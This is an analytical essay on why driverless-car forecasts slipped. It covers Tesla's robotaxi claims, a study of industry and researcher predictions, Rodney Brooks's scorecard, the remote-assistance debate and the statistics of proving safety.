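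Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with a small number of Model Y cars and invited passengers who paid a flat $4.20. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but the service was driverless only on a technicality, because a Tesla safety monitor in the front passenger seat watched the road and could stop the car. Waymo was at a similar stage in late 2017, when AP reported that it planned to put an employee in the back seat with a button to stop the van.

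Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla was removing the monitors in Austin, but removing them all took much longer. Seven months later, data from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that follows the fleet, suggested that the whole Austin service was running without them, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, also described this only as a possibility.

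On 22 July Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). By 3 September the total had passed one million (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026), an increase of roughly 14,000 miles a day.

On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not said whether this included supervised trips or testing. It probably did, because to add nine million unsupervised miles in 90 days, Tesla's growing fleet would have had to average 100,000 miles a day, about seven times its summer rate. Waymo's total was over 200 million.

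Many of the newer cars are Cybercabs, two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, much like the vehicle Ford had promised for 2021. They were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas at the start of December, and Tesla planned to add Miami on December 10. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that 1,107 were registered in the state in late November and that riders had logged 518 of them. The 518 is the nearest thing to a count of Tesla cars working without supervision, but it is rough because it leaves out the Model Ys and may include Cybercabs no longer in service. Even if all 1,107 were carrying passengers, they would be about 0.1% of Musk's million.

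They were also purpose-built taxis, rather than customers' cars activated by a software update, as Musk had described in 2019. In October Tesla said that private buyers might receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026. According to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026), buyers would have no way of using them yet, which suggests that owners still could not rent out their cars through Tesla's planned network.

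## Did other forecasters do better, and why did the dates slip?

Researchers, consultants and government agencies also predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues from Clemson and Michigan State universities compared these forecasts with the industry's in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*. They included forecasts for passenger cars in the United States or worldwide and stopped collecting them in September 2022.

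### Researchers against the industry

The team searched four databases of studies and reports, got 2,421 results and read 633 in full. Only 100 contained a forecast, and most of those repeated someone else's. After tracing the repeated forecasts to their origins, the team had 67 timelines from 43 sources. There were too many company forecasts to search for in the same way, so the team gathered 36 from press releases and news reports about the major firms, and warned that this sample might be biased.

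The median company forecast was 3.5 years for robotaxis and 4.5 years for private cars. The median for research and government sources was about 6 years. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that no group had met any of its dates for mass deployment.

The groups were often forecasting different products, which makes the gap between them look larger than it is. In the research and government sources, the median predicted wait for a car to reach the market was 13 years for Level 5, but only 5 years for Level 4 and 4 years in sources that meant either level. Where a source gave a range of years, these medians use the earliest. Researchers forecasting roughly the same product as the companies were about as optimistic.

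The researchers were no better at predicting the number of driverless cars. Most who forecast driverless cars' share of the total fleet expected it to be 10% to 25% by 2030. America has about 260 million cars, so even 10% would be 26 million. Waymo's recall filings in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, fewer than two for every 100,000 cars in the country.

The finding that nobody met a date also needs to be read with care. Agrawal and colleagues set no number of cars that would count as mass deployment. They marked 23 of the 36 company forecasts as missed, including two for 2022 that still had three months to run. Another 12 had not come due. The companies had made all of their forecasts in 2012 or later, so almost any that could be checked by 2022 was short-range, and forecasts for later dates, such as 2030, could not yet be counted as missed.

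The team also coded some forecasts harshly or imprecisely. It entered Chris Urmson's remark about his son's driving licence as a prediction that self-driving cars would be "ubiquitous" by 2019, although Urmson called it a goal when he repeated it in 2015. It classed GM's promise of cars with no backup driver as a forecast about cars with a safety driver. Six of the 36 forecasts are Tesla's. Reporters write up bold promises, and a company that expects nothing before 2035 rarely announces it, so a collection like this is better evidence of how famous promises fared than of what engineers in the industry believed.

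Several of the forecasts still open in 2022 had come due by the end of 2025. Three of them show how mixed the results were:

- **Motional, 2023.** This self-driving company planned a taxi service with Lyft in major American cities. It did not have a driverless one by then. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025), who has kept score of such promises since 2018, counted only three such services in the country up to the end of 2024: Waymo, Cruise and Amazon's Zoox.
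- **Aurora, 2024.** Urmson, by then Aurora's chief executive, expected self-driving taxis to be on the road. They were, but they were Waymo's, which gave four million rides that year.
- **Nissan, 2025.** The company expected driverless cars to be commercially available. At the end of 2025 the public could ride in driverless taxis but could not buy a driverless car from Nissan or anyone else.

The Aurora forecast came true because it asked for little: some hundreds or thousands of cars, in no particular city, from any company.

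### A sceptic's dates

Brooks used to direct MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and has founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts and promised to score them every January until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year, meaning he expected the event not to happen before that year but did not promise it would happen then.

Brooks was cautious mainly because new technology takes far longer to spread than a demonstration suggests. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres per hour. Brooks wrote that the thirty years of research since then had focused mostly on the driving itself and hardly at all on picking people up, setting them down or dealing with police and tow trucks. Sensors were still too expensive, and nobody had settled the rules on liability.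 He expected the first services to be confined to certain cities, areas, hours and weather, with human drivers filling in at other times, which describes Waymo in Phoenix quite well.

| Brooks's forecast | No earlier than | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on hours and weather | 2022 | Held, unless the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city |
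| Similar services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Held. Waymo had five at the end of 2025 |
| Similar services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Very likely to hold. Waymo was in 15 in late October |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off point | 2032 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by 2024, with remote help |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027, and by 2031 | No city had done so |

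(The first date reads 2021 in the tables from Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, onwards. The change does not affect the result.)

Brooks did well at predicting how slowly services would spread from city to city. In 2019, he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee also correctly doubted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020, when there were none. But "no earlier than" forecasts are easy to get right, because delays can't prove them wrong. Brooks has partly conceded this. He had expected special freeway lanes for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and when nobody tried to build them, he asked whether he deserved credit for the date.

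Events went against Brooks on only one forecast, the one for 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this". If that service counts, it arrived eight years before his date, a bigger miss than Sergey Brin's five-year forecast from 2012, which was about three years too early. Brooks did not mark himself wrong. Because humans help Waymo's cars from a distance, he put the service in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but differ from what people had expected.

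### Does remote help disqualify a driverless taxi?

Brooks had already refused to count the Phoenix service. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), he objected that Waymo still had "remote overseers" and would not say whether each looked after more than one car. If every car needed a full-time employee, the company would have saved nothing by moving the driver to an office.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks counts three groups of people who help self-driving cars operate. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open, for around $20 each time. Brooks has estimated that remote staff give an instruction every mile or two, and later every few miles, but he relied on reports because the companies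 do not advertise the rate.

Waymo says its software does all the driving and its staff only advise. On its website, it describes the technology as "always in control from pickup to destination", according to a column carried by ArcaMax. The two accounts are compatible because staff can advise a car without driving it.

They differ over what to call the result, and Brooks's case is weak. He argues that Level 4 does not allow remote help, but SAE International's definitions do. His 2018 forecast did not mention remote help. A year later he explained that "truly driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely", which would rule out remote driving but not advice. He extended the objection to remote overseers only after Waymo had opened in Phoenix.

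His economic argument is stronger. Robotaxis were appealing because operators would not need to pay drivers, and every helper reduces that saving. The argument also fits his 2018 statement that his dates were for "viable sustainable businesses" and not for demonstrations. Alphabet doesn't publish separate results for Waymo, so outsiders can't tell whether the San Francisco service is such a business.

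A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 gave both sides some evidence. Traffic lights went dark across large parts of the city, and by nightfall stopped Waymo cars were blocking many busy intersections. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces much of Waymo's explanation. Waymo wrote that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a person before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that staff fell behind and the cars waited. Waymo paused the service and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

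A taxi driver can cross at a dark traffic light without asking anyone, and a fleet that relies on a shared pool of helpers can stall all at once. Both points support Brooks. But the cars did get through thousands of dark signals, and Waymo said the requests for help were a precaution from its early days that it could now relax by telling the software when the power was out. Waymo's explanation left out how many crossings needed a human answer, which would show how much the cars depended on help.

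In July 2026 Brooks relaxed his rule and said he would count services with remote help towards his forecast of 50 cities, but he left open his 2032 forecast, which concerns one city. It is hard to see why remote help would be acceptable in 50 cities but not in one, and by the relaxed standard the 2032 forecast has failed.

### Why the cars came late

A date can slip because the work went slowly or because the forecaster set it too early. Most of the usual explanations are about slow work.

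**Rare situations** have the most evidence behind them. Brooks blamed the "long tail" of unusual events, but added that some "pretty common aspects of normal driving" had been enough to hold the cars up. Brin complained about construction zones, for example, in 2012, and California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because of them in November 2026. Brooks has seen other such situations himself. In November 2025 an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past a lorry that was delivering a nine-foot load outside his house. He walked towards the car to make it back up, but it tried twice more before turning round, probably on instructions from a human. His encounters prove little alone, but they match the later admissions of Ford's Jim Hackett and Tesla's Elon Musk that they had been too optimistic.

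**Proof of safety** is a more subtle obstacle, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars were no deadlier. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a car has exactly that rate. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a tester needs enough death-free miles for this chance to fall to 5%:

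n ≈ −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years even if no one died. By the same method, a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

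Waymo had nothing close to this when it opened in Phoenix. It published its safety data only afterwards (Waymo, 2020), and Schwall and colleagues could report just 65,000 miles without a safety driver.

| Waymo's driving | Miles | Share of 275 million |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, with safety drivers, 2019 | 6.1 million | 2.2% |
| Phoenix, driverless, January 2019 to September 2020 | 65,000 | 0.02% |
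| All driverless miles, as published by December 2025 | 96 million | 35% |
| Total cited in December 2026 | Over 200 million | Over 73% |

The 96 million comes from CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025).

Injury rates are easier to test than death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives a requirement of about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Even so, 65,000 miles was far too few. An average human driver would have about a 95% chance of covering that distance without a reported injury, so a clean record would have shown almost nothing about safety.

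The miles with safety drivers were more informative about minor crashes. *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, a commentary on the 2020 data, estimated that a good human driver would have 40 to 60 mostly trivial incidents in 6.1 million miles, about six of them causing injury. Waymo had 47, none of them the car's fault according to the commentary, but 29 were simulated, so the comparison depends on how reliable the simulations were. Better evidence came later from *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, in which Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel, though that is only about a quarter of the 3.9 million.

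A strict demand for statistical proof of safety can't explain the delay, because Waymo opened without such proof. A looser demand for evidence probably did matter. GM's Cruise said it was postponing its 2019 launch to do more testing, and Waymo spent nearly three years moving from its first driverless vans to a service open to ordinary customers. Large fleets also make statistical proof much easier to get. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the necessary 275 million miles in about six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. If Waymo's half a million rides a week involve as much driving per ride as its California rides, it now covers that distance in about 16 months.

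**The Uber crash** in Tempe in March 2018, in which a test car killed a pedestrian, is harder to connect to the missed dates. Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that crashes damage public opinion of driverless cars. But Waymo announced its plan for up to 20,000 Jaguars nine days after the crash, and that December it began selling rides in the neighbouring suburbs. GM kept its 2019 target for another year. Uber handed over its self-driving division in December 2020, along with $400 million in cash according to Brooks, but Agrawal and colleagues attribute the sale to cost-cutting in the pandemic. It is plausible, but still conjecture, that the crash made companies slower to remove their safety drivers.

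**Regulation** delayed some plans, such as GM's car without a steering wheel. Agrawal and colleagues go much further and call the lack of consistent rules the most critical barrier. They point out that only 19 states had passed laws on testing by July 2022, and infer that the others did not permit it. But they also report that Google tested legally in California in 2010, before the state had any such law, which contradicts that inference. Arizona is the best check on their argument because it regulated driverless cars very lightly, and Waymo still took 35 months there to get from its first driverless vans to its public launch.

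Money problems better explain why companies gave up than why they were late. Ford closed its robotaxi business in 2022, a year after its target date, and GM closed its own in 2024, five years after its target date. But both had already backed away from their promises in 2019, when they were still investing heavily and Covid had not yet strained budgets. Brooks also rejects the pandemic as an excuse, arguing that a good forecast should allow for the unexpected.

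**The incentive to impress investors** could explain why some dates were too early from the start. GM and Musk both announced their dates to investors. Brooks wrote that Musk's forecast "certainly helped Tesla's stock price", but offered no figures. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that financial interests biased the companies' forecasts, intentionally or not. The motive is clear, but nobody has shown that executives privately expected later dates. The incentive also can't be the whole explanation, because researchers with no shares to sell expected Level 4 cars almost as soon.
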